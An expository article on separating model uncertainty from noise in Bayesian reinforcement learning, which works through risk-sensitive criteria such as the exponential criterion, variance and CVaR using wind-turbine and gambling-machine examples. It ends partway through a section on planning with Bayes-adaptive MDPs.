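# Separating model uncertainty from noise in Bayesian reinforcement learning and safe policy search

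## Two sources of uncertainty in a learned decision problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the results of its actions. A Bayesian agent keeps a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work and updates that distribution as data come in. The agent can be unsure what an action will do for two reasons. The environment may be random, so the same action in the same situation can have different results. The agent's model of the environment, which it learned from limited data, may also be wrong. Researchers call the randomness aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and the doubt about the model epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty.

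### States, actions and policies

A wind turbine's controller reads measurements such as rotor speed, blade angle and power output at short intervals, then adjusts the blades and the generator. The next measurements depend on those adjustments and on the wind. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines an MDP by five items: a set of states (here the possible measurements), a set of actions (the adjustments), the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a distribution over starting states, and a distribution over the reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A real turbine fits this description only if the state includes enough information. If the state omits rotor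 speed, for example, the history of the last minute also matters.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the return is the total reward along it:

$$\rho = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less when $\gamma < 1$, and the return is a plain sum when $\gamma = 1$. Engineers often count costs instead, such as lost power and blade wear, and a total cost is a return with its sign reversed. Because the wind varies, the same policy on the same turbine gives a different return on every run. The usual aim is therefore a high expected return, or a low expected cost.

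If the agent knows all the probabilities, it can find a good policy by planning, without having to learn anything. Difficulties arise when it has to estimate the probabilities.

### Learning a model and searching for a policy

Few operators would let a half-trained program experiment on a working turbine, but they do have logs of its operation. Learning from such logs is called offline or batch reinforcement learning. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) study this case in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, using a wind turbine simulator as one of their two test systems. Each data point consists of a state, the action that the existing controller took, and the state that followed.

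They use the triples to fit a dynamics model, which learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The model is a neural network with an extra input, a random number that represents unmeasured influences. It also adds random noise to the network's output. Given the same state and action twice, the model produces two different next states, much as a turbine would.

The program then uses the dynamics model in place of the turbine. It picks a starting state from the logs, applies the policy to get an action, feeds the state and action to the dynamics model to get the next state, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Each simulated trajectory is called a roll-out, and the average cost over many roll-outs estimates the policy's expected cost. Depeweg and colleagues use a second neural network as the policy. Because the model, policy and cost function are all differentiable,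 gradient descent can adjust the policy's weights until the estimated cost stops falling. This is policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, whereas value-based methods first estimate how good each state or action is and then derive a policy from those estimates.

Policy search is vulnerable to model errors because it tunes the policy on a model, and the operator then runs that policy on the real machine. An existing controller varies its actions little, so its logs cover a narrow band of states, and the model extrapolates outside that band. If the model predicts good performance in some region outside the band, an optimiser will tend to find that region, whether or not the prediction is correct.

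### A posterior over models, and ensembles

A single fitted model gives no warning of this. A Bayesian agent keeps many candidate models and weighs them. It begins with a prior, a probability $p(m)$ for each model $m$ before seeing any data. Each model implies a probability $p(D \mid m)$ for the data $D$ that the agent then observes, and Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(m \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid m)\, p(m)}{p(D)}$$

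The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. The update shifts weight toward models under which the data were likely. The posterior is also called the agent's belief.

Suppose that a certain blade adjustment, in a certain state, sometimes sends the rotor over its rated speed, with a probability $p$ that the agent does not know. The agent starts by treating every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 10 trials with 2 overspeeds, the posterior for $p$ has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12. After 1,000 trials with 200 overspeeds, the mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.013. The agent now knows $p$ well but still cannot tell whether the next trial will end in an overspeed. The update is similar when there are more than two possible next states. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues show that if the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, the agent updates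 it by adding the observed counts to its parameters.

Computing an exact posterior over the millions of weights in a neural network is infeasible, as Zanger (2026) explains in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so practitioners approximate it. A popular approach is to train an ensemble of several networks separately on the same task, each from different random starting weights. The networks all fit the data about equally well, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, they extrapolate differently, and their disagreement is used to estimate the spread of the posterior. However, the computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks, and the known links between ensembles and true posteriors hold only under certain conditions.

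*To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) describes an ensemble of probabilistic dynamics models as the usual way to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in model-based reinforcement learning. Because the models are probabilistic, each member predicts a distribution over next states and so has its own estimate of the noise. Differences between members reflect uncertainty about the model. A roll-out then involves drawing a model and, separately, drawing the random events within it.

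### The definitions

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues define the two kinds of uncertainty with two experiments. In the first, the agent runs the same policy many times on a single fixed MDP. The returns vary because transitions and rewards are random. This variability is aleatoric uncertainty, which they call internal uncertainty. In the second, the agent draws many MDPs from the posterior, runs the policy many times on each, and averages the returns within each MDP. Averaging cancels the noise, so the remaining variation between the averages comes from not knowing which MDP is the right one. This is epistemic uncertainty, which they call parametric uncertainty.

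The same definition covers any outcome $y$ that an agent might want to predict, such as tomorrow's power output, the next state, or the cost of a whole trajectory. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about $y$ that remains when the model is fixed, and epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the model. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on exploration in Bayesian reinforcement learning, similarly describes epistemic uncertainty as the degree of disagreement within the belief over model parameters.

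An agent that needs one forecast averages over its models, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid D) = \int p(y \mid m)\, p(m \mid D)\, dm$$

This average is the predictive distribution, and Zanger points out that it does not distinguish between the two sources of uncertainty. A forecast can be wide because all the models describe the outcome as random, or because each model predicts one definite outcome but the predictions differ.

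Whether an outcome counts as random depends on how the state is described and which candidate models are considered. For a wind turbine controller that measures only the rotor, gusts are noise. If a sensor measures the wind some way ahead of the blades, part of that noise becomes predictable. This definition does not require settling whether wind is fundamentally random. The posterior also depends on the candidate models, because it assigns probability only to models in that set. If none of them resembles the real turbine, the posterior can be narrow and the forecast still wrong.

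Many texts instead call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible and epistemic uncertainty reducible, meaning that more data would remove it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, traces this wording to a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal and a 2021 survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, quotes a definition based on randomness and lack of knowledge, calls it clear enough, and then notes that the same literature adds the claim about reducibility.

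The claim works as a rule of thumb. In the overspeed example, a thousand trials removed almost all the doubt about $p$ but left the one-in-five chance unchanged. But the definition concerns where an uncertainty comes from, while the claim concerns whether data can remove it, which depends on the data. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) treats source and reducibility as separate dimensions and gives the example of differences between human annotators, which belong to the data but can be reduced by better guidelines. Young constructs a case of pure model uncertainty that no amount of additional training data reduces. Similarly, turbine logs from a calm site may give the agent almost no information about storms, however many years they cover.

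### The coin machine and the fixed machine

Two imaginary gambling machines illustrate the distinction in a simple case. Each is an MDP with one state and one action, "play", which incurs a cost.

Each play of the coin machine costs 10 or 0 with probability one half each, independently of the other plays, and the agent knows this. The fixed machine costs either 10 on every play or 0 on every play. Somebody set it before the agent arrived, and the agent assigns probability one half to each setting.

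For a single play of the coin machine, the mean cost is $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 5$ and the variance is $\tfrac12 (10-5)^2 + \tfrac12 (0-5)^2 = 25$. The calculation is the same for the fixed machine, except that the probabilities of one half represent the agent's degrees of belief. Both predictive distributions assign probability one half to 10 and one half to 0, so no statistic of the one-play forecast can distinguish the machines.

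The pair of experiments can separate noise from model uncertainty. The coin machine has a single model in its posterior. Under repeated play with that model, the cost jumps between 0 and 10, with variance 25. Every draw from the posterior gives the same model, with an average cost of 5, so the averages do not vary and all of the uncertainty is noise. The fixed machine has two models in its posterior. The cost never changes within either model, but the average is 10 for one and 0 for the other, again with variance 25, so all of the uncertainty is model uncertainty.

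An ensemble would show the same contrast. On the coin machine, every member would predict an equal chance of 10 or 0. On the fixed machine, if the ensemble mirrored the agent's belief, half the members would predict 10 with certainty and the other half would predict 0 with certainty. A thousand simulated costs, pooled across members, would contain about five hundred tens and five hundred zeros for either machine. Recording which member produced each cost would reveal the difference.

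One real play also distinguishes the machines. Suppose it costs 10. On the coin machine, the forecast for the next play doesn't change. On the fixed machine, that cost has probability 1 under the "always 10" model and 0 under the other, so Bayes' rule puts all the posterior probability on "always 10", and the agent knows the cost of every later play.

Most problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. Zanger imagines a submersible that dives for treasure and reaches a point where it can go left, through strong random currents, or right. It has gone left 100 times and reached the treasure 90 times. It has gone right once, successfully. The outcome of the next dive to the left is uncertain mainly because of the currents, since 100 dives give a fairly good estimate of the success rate. The agent knows very little about the route to the right, although ranking the routes by observed success rate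 would put it first, at 100 per cent.

### What the distinction is for

Agents use the separated parts to avert risk, to explore, and to keep within safety limits.

The traditional way to account for an operator's aversion to variable costs is to penalize the spread of the cost over all roll-outs. That penalty treats the coin machine and the fixed machine alike. Depeweg and colleagues weight noise and model uncertainty separately. Penalizing noise steers the turbine away from states in which turbulence makes the cost erratic. Penalizing model uncertainty keeps it in states where the candidate models agree on the cost, so the predicted cost is more likely to match the real one. An operator may well want to penalize one heavily and the other lightly, though whether the separation changes the best decision depends on the problem.

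During exploration, an agent seeks out model uncertainty instead of avoiding it. In Zanger's submersible example, the vessel sinks one level per step, moving left or right each time, and reaches the treasure only if it always moves right. At a depth of 25 levels, a submersible that chooses at random finds the treasure with probability $2^{-25}$ per dive, or about once in thirty million dives. One that steers each dive towards an action it has not yet tried needs only a few hundred dives, because the grid has 325 states with two actions each. This search works only if the agent can distinguish model uncertainty from noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the standard failure, in which an agent that seeks out prediction errors stays in front of a television showing random images. The agent keeps failing to predict the images but learns nothing from them, just as it would learn nothing from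 a thousandth play of the coin machine.

Model uncertainty also affects safety limits. A turbine has a maximum rotor speed, and a controller can allow for gusts by keeping a margin below it, wide enough that the wind rarely pushes the rotor over the limit. But the controller computes that margin from its model, so if the model understates the gusts, the margin is too thin and the calculation doesn't reveal the error. To keep the real machine within the limit, the controller must also allow for the other models that the data don't rule out. Zanger gives a simple version of such caution. The submersible now crosses waters with krakens in unknown places and has only the logbooks of earlier divers, so it pieces together a route from logged actions and treats every unlogged one as dangerous. This blunt rule may forbid many harmless actions, and if no chain of logged actions leads to the treasure,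 the submersible never gets there.

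## Risk-sensitive control when the model is known

When control theorists began working on risk in the 1970s, they assumed that the controller had a correct model of the system. That left noise as the only source of uncertainty, and they had to decide how much weight to give it.

A controller that minimises expected cost ignores everything about the cost distribution except its mean. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example by Heger that compares two policies. Excluding a later reward that both receive, the first has an average return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while the second always returns 310. Ranking by expected return favours the first, but an operator who could not survive a return of 44 would choose the second.

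The opposite extreme is to plan for the worst disturbance that could occur. Wang and Chapman (2021) point out in *Risk-averse autonomous systems* that this requires reliable bounds on the disturbances, and that the resulting policy may be too cautious to use. They place risk-averse methods between planning for the average and planning for the worst.

### The exponential criterion

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, optimised the "certain equivalent" of a random total, meaning the fixed amount that the decision maker would accept in its place. For a random total cost $C$ it is

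$$J_\theta(C) = \frac{1}{\theta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta C}\right]$$

where a larger positive $\theta$ means stronger aversion to risk. The exponential inflates large costs more than small ones before the averaging, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost. For one play of the coin machine at $\theta = 0.1$,

$$J_{0.1} = 10 \log\left(\tfrac12 e^{0} + \tfrac12 e^{1}\right) \approx 6.20$$

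An agent with this criterion would pay up to 6.20 to avoid a play that costs 5 on average.

For small $\theta$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$J_\theta(C) \approx \mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\theta}{2} \operatorname{Var}(C)$$

which is $5 + 0.05 \cdot 25 = 6.25$ for the coin machine. The formula is exact when the cost has a normal distribution, but it can fail badly for large $\theta$. At $\theta = 1$ the exact value is 9.31, while the approximation gives 17.5, although no play can cost more than 10. The exact criterion always lies between the mean, which it approaches as $\theta$ shrinks to zero, and the highest possible cost, which it approaches as $\theta$ grows.

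Exponential criteria equate risk with variance only where the approximation holds, so García and Fernández's objection that they do so applies only there. Elsewhere the criterion combines all the moments of the cost. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, argue that this makes the criterion harder to interpret and $\theta$ harder to choose. The sign of $\theta$ can also cause confusion, because authors who maximise returns often make negative values risk-averse, and García and Fernández use both conventions.

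### Why it allows step-by-step optimisation

Dynamic programming solves an MDP backwards. It finds the best action for the last step in every state, then uses those results for the step before, and so on. This works only if the best action doesn't depend on the costs already incurred.

The exponential criterion has this property because $e^{\theta(\text{past} + \text{future})} = e^{\theta \cdot \text{past}} \cdot e^{\theta \cdot \text{future}}$. Past costs multiply the score of every available action by the same factor, so they cannot change the ranking. Suppose an agent with $\theta = 0.1$ must either pay 6 or play the coin machine. It pays the 6 whether it has already paid nothing or 10, because 6 is less than the machine's risk-adjusted cost of 6.20.

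An agent that minimises the expected square of its total cost is also averse to risk, but its choice depends on what it has already paid. If it has paid nothing, it pays the 6, since $6^2 = 36$ is less than the 50 expected from playing. If it has already paid 10, it plays, since $16^2 = 256$ is more than the average of $10^2$ and $20^2$, which is 250. To act optimally, this agent has to include its running total in the state, which makes the problem much larger.

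With $V_t(s)$ for the lowest achievable value of the exponential criterion from step $t$ onwards, the backward recursion is

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \left\{ c(s,a) + \frac{1}{\theta} \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\theta V_{t+1}(s')} \right\}$$

This recursion differs from the ordinary one only in how it averages over next states. Howard and Matheson used this kind of value iteration for finite-horizon processes. For infinite horizons, they developed a policy iteration procedure that finds the best policy among those that use the same rule at every step. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that, over a finite horizon, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the step number.

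Few other criteria decompose in this way. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) cites a 2009 theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer on the "tower property", which allows the risk of a total cost to be computed in stages, first for each possible next outcome and then across those outcomes. Among relevant risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost, only the expectation and the exponential criterion have this property.

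Discounting makes the agent's effective aversion to risk fade over time, because a cost at step $t$ enters the exponent with weight $\theta\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\theta = 0.1$, the effective parameter after 22 steps is about 0.01, and the agent would pay only about 5.12 to avoid the coin machine. If the alternative to playing were to pay 6, the agent would therefore refuse to play at the start but agree to play later. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) gives this time inconsistency as a reason not to exponentiate the discounted return directly.

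### Linear systems and Jacobson's game

Many engineering problems have linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and normally distributed noise. In these problems, the controller that minimises the expected cost acts as if every future disturbance were equal to its mean, a property called "certainty equivalence". More noise raises the expected cost but does not change the control rule.

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, replaced the expected quadratic cost with the expected exponential of that cost. The best controller was still linear, but it now depended on the covariance of the noise. A one-step example shows why. An object is at position $x$, the controller pushes it by $u$, and a random disturbance $w$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ moves it further. The cost is $u^2 + (x+u+w)^2$. Its expectation is $u^2 + (x+u)^2 + \sigma^2$,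 so the best push is $u = -x/2$ for any $\sigma^2$. The exponential criterion works out as

$$u^2 + \frac{(x+u)^2}{1 - 2\theta\sigma^2} + \text{a constant}$$

Now the noise variance affects how heavily the controller weighs the remaining distance. At $x = 3$ and $\theta = 0.25$, the risk-neutral push is $-1.5$, while the risk-averse push is $-1.6$ if the variance is 0.25 and $-2$ if it is 1. If $2\theta\sigma^2$ reaches 1, the criterion is infinite for every push, so the problem has no solution at that level of risk aversion.

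Jacobson also found that his controllers match the solutions of deterministic games. Risk aversion corresponds to a noncooperative game in which an opponent chooses the disturbance to raise the cost but is penalized for large disturbances. In the one-step example the penalty is $w^2/(2\theta\sigma^2)$, or $2w^2$ when the variance is 1. The opponent's best choice is then $w = 1$ and the controller's is $u = -2$, the same control that risk aversion gives.

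Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, generalised Jacobson's work and showed that a modified certainty equivalence still holds. The controller can still estimate the state separately, using a version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a state through noisy measurements. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, explain the modification in two steps. The controller first solves the problem as if the future disturbances were known, as before. It then forecasts those disturbances with a deliberately pessimistic model. In the example, forecasting $w = 1$ with certainty means minimising $u^2 + (3 + u + 1)^2$, which again gives $u = -2$.

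### Aversion to noise as protection against model error

The game is a special case of a general identity. Let $P$ be the model that the controller assumes and $Q$ any alternative. The relative entropy $D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_c Q(c) \log \frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$ measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$, and is zero only if they agree. Then

$$\frac{1}{\theta} \log \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\theta C}\right] = \max_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[C] - \frac{1}{\theta} D(Q \,\|\, P) \right\}$$

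The exponential criterion under $P$ equals the maximum, over all alternative models, of the expected cost minus a penalty for the model's distance from $P$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* links this to the classical Donsker–Varadhan formula.

The proof takes two lines. Define a reweighted model $Q^*(c) = P(c)\, e^{\theta c} / \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\theta C}]$, which shifts probability towards high costs. Substituting it into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every $Q$,

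$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C] - \frac{1}{\theta} D(Q \,\|\, P) = \frac{1}{\theta} \log \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\theta C}\right] - \frac{1}{\theta} D(Q \,\|\, Q^*)$$

Relative entropy is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when $Q = Q^*$, where its last term disappears.

On the coin machine with $\theta = 0.1$, the worst model assigns probability $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$ to a cost of 10. The expected cost under that model is 7.31. The model's relative entropy from the fair coin is 0.111, and the deduction is ten times that, or 1.11, so the difference is 6.20, as before. A more pessimistic model that puts the probability at 0.9 has an expected cost of 9, but its deduction is 3.68, so the difference is only 5.32.

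Rearranging the identity shows that the expected cost under any model $Q$ is at most $J_\theta(C) + D(Q \,\|\, P)/\theta$. For example, if the coin machine really charges 10 with probability 0.6, the bound is 6.40 and the true mean is 6. Lowering the exponential criterion therefore also lowers a bound on the controller's cost under every nearby model, even if the designer only wanted to reduce the effects of noise. Similar results hold for whole MDPs. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) connects the long-run exponential cost to the worst average cost over transition probabilities within a relative-entropy limit.

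The risk-sensitive criterion does not distinguish aversion to risk from distrust of the model. In Hansen and Sargent's linear-quadratic setting, a decision maker who trusts the model but dislikes risk follows the same decision rule, when the parameters match, as one who is indifferent to risk but distrusts the model. In a model of household saving fitted to US data, a household that distrusts its income forecast and has a discount factor of 0.9971 chooses the same consumption plan as a more patient household that fully trusts the forecast and has a discount factor of 0.9995. An observer who saw only a household's spending could not infer its motive.

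The same ambiguity affects the two gambling machines. The fixed machine has the same one-play forecast as the coin machine, so its exponential criterion is also 6.20, and its worst alternative also assigns probability 0.73 to a cost of 10. That probability represents a biased coin for the coin machine, but a stronger belief in the "always 10" setting for the fixed machine.

The protection is also incomplete. The designer chooses $\theta$, and the formula does not tie it to the amount of data behind the model, so a model fitted to ten observations receives the same allowance for error as one fitted to ten thousand. The comparison also excludes any alternative that allows an outcome with probability zero under $P$, because its relative entropy is infinite. For example, if a controller wrongly assumes that a machine always costs 0, the criterion is 0 at every $\theta$, and no degree of risk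 aversion helps.

### Variance of the return

Penalising the variance directly seems simpler. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derived a recursion for the variance of the discounted return under a fixed policy. With $v(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ and $\mathcal{V}(s)$ for its variance,

$$\mathcal{V}(s) = \operatorname{Var}\left[r + \gamma v(s')\right] + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, \mathcal{V}(s')$$

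The first term is the variability due to the next reward and the next state. The second is the average variability that remains after that step.

The recursion evaluates a given policy, but Sobel showed why standard policy improvement cannot use it to find the best one. Policy improvement relies on monotonicity, which means that if one continuation is at least as good as another from every state, it remains so after any common first step. Variance lacks this property. In Sobel's counterexample, state 2 gives a reward of 1 per step forever and state 1 gives none. One policy moves from state 1 to state 2 immediately, and another stays in state 1 forever. Both have zero variance from either state. Suppose each policy is preceded by the same random step, in which an agent in state 1 moves to state 2 with probability one half and otherwise stays there. With a discount factor of 0.5, the variance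 from state 1 becomes 0.0625 for the policy that moves and 0.25 for the one that stays, because the expected returns of the two states are further apart under the policy that stays.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that maximising the mean return under a limit on its variance is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. It also gives a two-step example in which the best policy under such a limit sometimes declines a reward. The agent can stop with nothing or take a random reward of 0 or 1, after which it can accept or decline a further reward of 1. If the variance must be zero, the best policy takes the random reward, then accepts the further reward after a 0 and declines it after a 1, so the total is always 1. Always accepting would give a total of 1 or 2, which is never worse, but the limit rules it out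 because variance counts deviations above the mean as heavily as those below it.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end of the distribution. At level $\alpha$ it is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, or equivalently

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha} \mathbb{E}\left[\max(C - \eta, 0)\right] \right\}$$

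where the best $\eta$ is the threshold at which the worst fraction begins. For the coin machine at $\alpha = 0.8$, the worst 80 per cent of plays consist of all the tens, which make up 50 per cent, and enough zeros to fill the other 30. The average is $5/0.8 = 6.25$. At any $\alpha$ of one half or less, CVaR is 10.

CVaR also has a worst-model form, which *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) states for rewards. The alternative models can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.8$, they can raise the probability of a 10 from 0.5 to 0.625, which again gives 6.25. CVaR thus sets a hard limit on the alternative models, while the exponential criterion penalizes them gradually. According to *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023),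 Chow and others showed that this equivalence extends to whole MDPs, with multiplicative errors in the transition probabilities.

CVaR is a "coherent" risk measure, meaning it satisfies a standard set of axioms, but the exponential criterion is not, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. One axiom requires that doubling every cost doubles the risk. Doubling the coin machine's charges to 20 or 0 doubles CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$ to 12.5, but raises the exponential criterion at $\theta = 0.1$ from 6.20 to 14.34. A designer who switches from euros to cents must therefore also change $\theta$.

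### Risk over the whole return or at each step

A static criterion applies a risk measure once, to the total cost of a trajectory, while a nested criterion applies it at each step, to the immediate cost plus the risk already computed for the steps that follow. For a risk measure $\rho$ and two steps, the static form is $\rho(c_0 + c_1)$, and the nested form is $\rho(c_0 + \rho(c_1 \mid s_1))$, where $s_1$ is the state after the first step.

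Static and nested risk measures can give very different values. Over two plays of the coin machine, the total is 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. Static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ averages the worst half of these outcomes, giving 15. Nested CVaR counts each play as 10, giving 20. Over a hundred plays, the static value is about 540, while the nested value is 1,000, the total if every play is lost. Nesting ignores the tendency of independent gains and losses to cancel. For the exponential criterion without discounting, the two forms agree because of the tower property, and both give 12.40 for two plays.

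Nesting makes computation easier. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give conditions under which the nested form has an optimal policy that uses the same rule at every step. They handle the static form by enlarging the state. For static CVaR, an exact method adds the running total cost to the state.

Many researchers preferred a method that Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015, which needs less computation and instead adds the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1, to the state. Hau and colleagues showed that this method can return the wrong policy however finely it divides the risk levels. In the worst-model form of CVaR, an adversary decides how to spread the risk over the possible next states. In the true problem, the policy must work without knowing the adversary's choice. The 2015 method lets the policy respond to that choice,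 so the computed value can be better than any real policy achieves. The method's decomposition of CVaR remains valid for evaluating a fixed policy, which may explain why the error went unnoticed for years. By the time it was found, the error had spread to applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles, and to one method for problems with a belief over models.

### Learning risk-sensitive policies

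The methods so far need the transition probabilities. Model-free reinforcement learning does without them and adjusts its value estimates after each observed step. The exponential criterion fits this approach poorly because it takes the logarithm of an average, which a single observation can't provide. Applying the formula to one cost at a time returns that cost, so the agent learns the ordinary mean.

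García and Fernández describe a 2002 method by Mihatsch and Neuneier that leaves the return unchanged and instead reweights the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent predicted for a state and the value suggested by what happened next. The agent multiplies its update by $1 + \kappa$ when the outcome is worse than predicted and by $1 - \kappa$ when it is better, where $\kappa$ is between $-1$ and 1. For one play of the coin machine, the estimated cost settles at $5(1 + \kappa)$, where the upward and downward updates balance on average. This estimate is 5 when $\kappa = 0$ and approaches 10 as $\kappa$ approaches 1.

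García and Fernández report that this rule has the same limiting behaviour as exponential utility. Delétang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, counter that its policies have no formal correspondence to the exponential criterion, and propose a different learning rule intended to have one. The coin machine suggests that both statements can be true. Both criteria range from the mean to the worst case, and the reweighted estimate at $\kappa = 0.24$ equals the exponential value at $\theta = 0.1$, which is 6.20. But if the costs double, the reweighted estimate doubles to 12.40 while the exponential value rises to 14.34. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* presents what it describes as the first algorithms in the style of Q-learning, a standard model-free method, for exponential utility in discounted MDPs.

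García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. Methods that change exploration use outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or a risk measure that guides the choice of actions. Methods that change the objective use worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria, constraints on the policy, or one of a few criteria borrowed from finance. The risk-sensitive criteria include the exponential criterion and weighted sums of return and risk, where risk can mean variance, Mihatsch and Neuneier's reweighted errors, or the probability of reaching an error state.

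The survey divides the worst-case group into "inherent uncertainty", where the agent guards against the worst trajectory that a known model allows, and "parameter uncertainty", where it guards against the worst model in a set. It does not divide the risk-sensitive group this way.

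## When the distinction changes the right decision

A survey does not need to divide risk-sensitive criteria into those for model uncertainty and those for noise if the source of uncertainty never affects which action is best. Standard decision theory contains an argument that it never does.

### The argument that the split is idle

An agent has to choose one action $a$, and its utility $u(a,y)$ depends on that action and on an outcome $y$. If it knew the model $m$, it would average the utility over the outcomes. Since it doesn't, it averages those averages over its models, and the order of the two steps makes no difference:

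$$\int p(m \mid D) \sum_y p(y \mid a, m)\, u(a,y)\, dm = \sum_y p(y \mid a, D)\, u(a,y)$$

The right-hand side contains only the predictive distribution, which combines noise and model uncertainty. One play of the coin machine and one play of the fixed machine have the same predictive distribution, so an expected-utility maximiser values them equally, however risk-averse it is.

Marinacci's *Model Uncertainty* (2015) notes that computing expected utility in these two stages reduces model uncertainty to ordinary risk and so ignores the distinction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same principle, that the best action given predictive beliefs and a loss function is the one with the lowest expected loss. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, by a panel on earthquake hazard, gives the example of a coin flip. Before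 the flip, all the uncertainty about the result is aleatory. After the flip, while the coin is still covered, the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic, but a rational person should be just as willing to bet as before.

The equation is correct, so any objection must be to the situation it describes. In that situation, the agent acts once and has no later use for what it observes. It holds a single probability distribution over models, judges actions by expected utility alone, and has no available action that would improve the model or the machine. The action it chooses is also best only according to its own beliefs, and Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that such optimality is not evidence of how well those beliefs match reality.

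The forecast must also be joint if the utility may depend on several events together. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent. Suppose a turbine has two emergency brakes of the same make and runs away only if both fail. If each brake is known to fail independently 10 per cent of the time, both fail with probability 0.01. If instead the make is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 20 per cent of the time, each brake still fails with probability 0.1, but both fail with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.2^2 = 0.02$. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 would then understate the risk by half. A correct joint forecast includes this dependence and need not label its source.

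### Planning with a belief that changes

An agent that acts repeatedly can use early results to choose later actions. To plan for this, it needs a model of the problem that includes its own learning. A Bayes-adaptive MDP includes this learning by adding the agent's belief $b$ to the ordinary state $s$, where $b(m)$ is the probability the agent gives to candidate model $m$. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, treats it as a special case of a partially observable MDP, a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The hidden part is which candidate model is true, and it never changes.

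When action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ at cost $c$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(m) = \frac{P_m(s', c \mid s, a)\, b(m)}{\bar P_b(s', c \mid s, a)}, \qquad \bar P_b(s', c \mid s, a) = \sum_m b(m)\, P_m(s', c \mid s, a)$$

The denominator is the predictive probability of what the agent has just observed. The lowest achievable expected cost from step $t$ onwards then satisfies the usual backward recursion, with the belief as part of the state:

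$$V_t(s, b) = \min_a \sum_{s', c} \bar P_b(s', c \mid s, a) \left[ c + V_{t+1}(s', b') \right]$$

The agent needs to remember only its current state and belief, because any two histories that end in the same state and belief imply the same forecasts. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives a one-step counterpart. In a known environment with a hidden state, the posterior over states contains all the information in an observation that matters to a risk-neutral agent.

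Now give the agent ten plays, and let it choose before each one between the machine and a known alternative that costs exactly 5. With the coin machine, every choice costs 5 on average, so the total is 50 whatever the agent does. With the fixed machine, the agent should try one play. If it costs 10, the agent takes the alternative for the other nine and pays 55 in all. If it costs 0, the agent keeps playing and pays nothing. The average is

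$$\tfrac12 (10 + 9 \cdot 5) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 27.5$$

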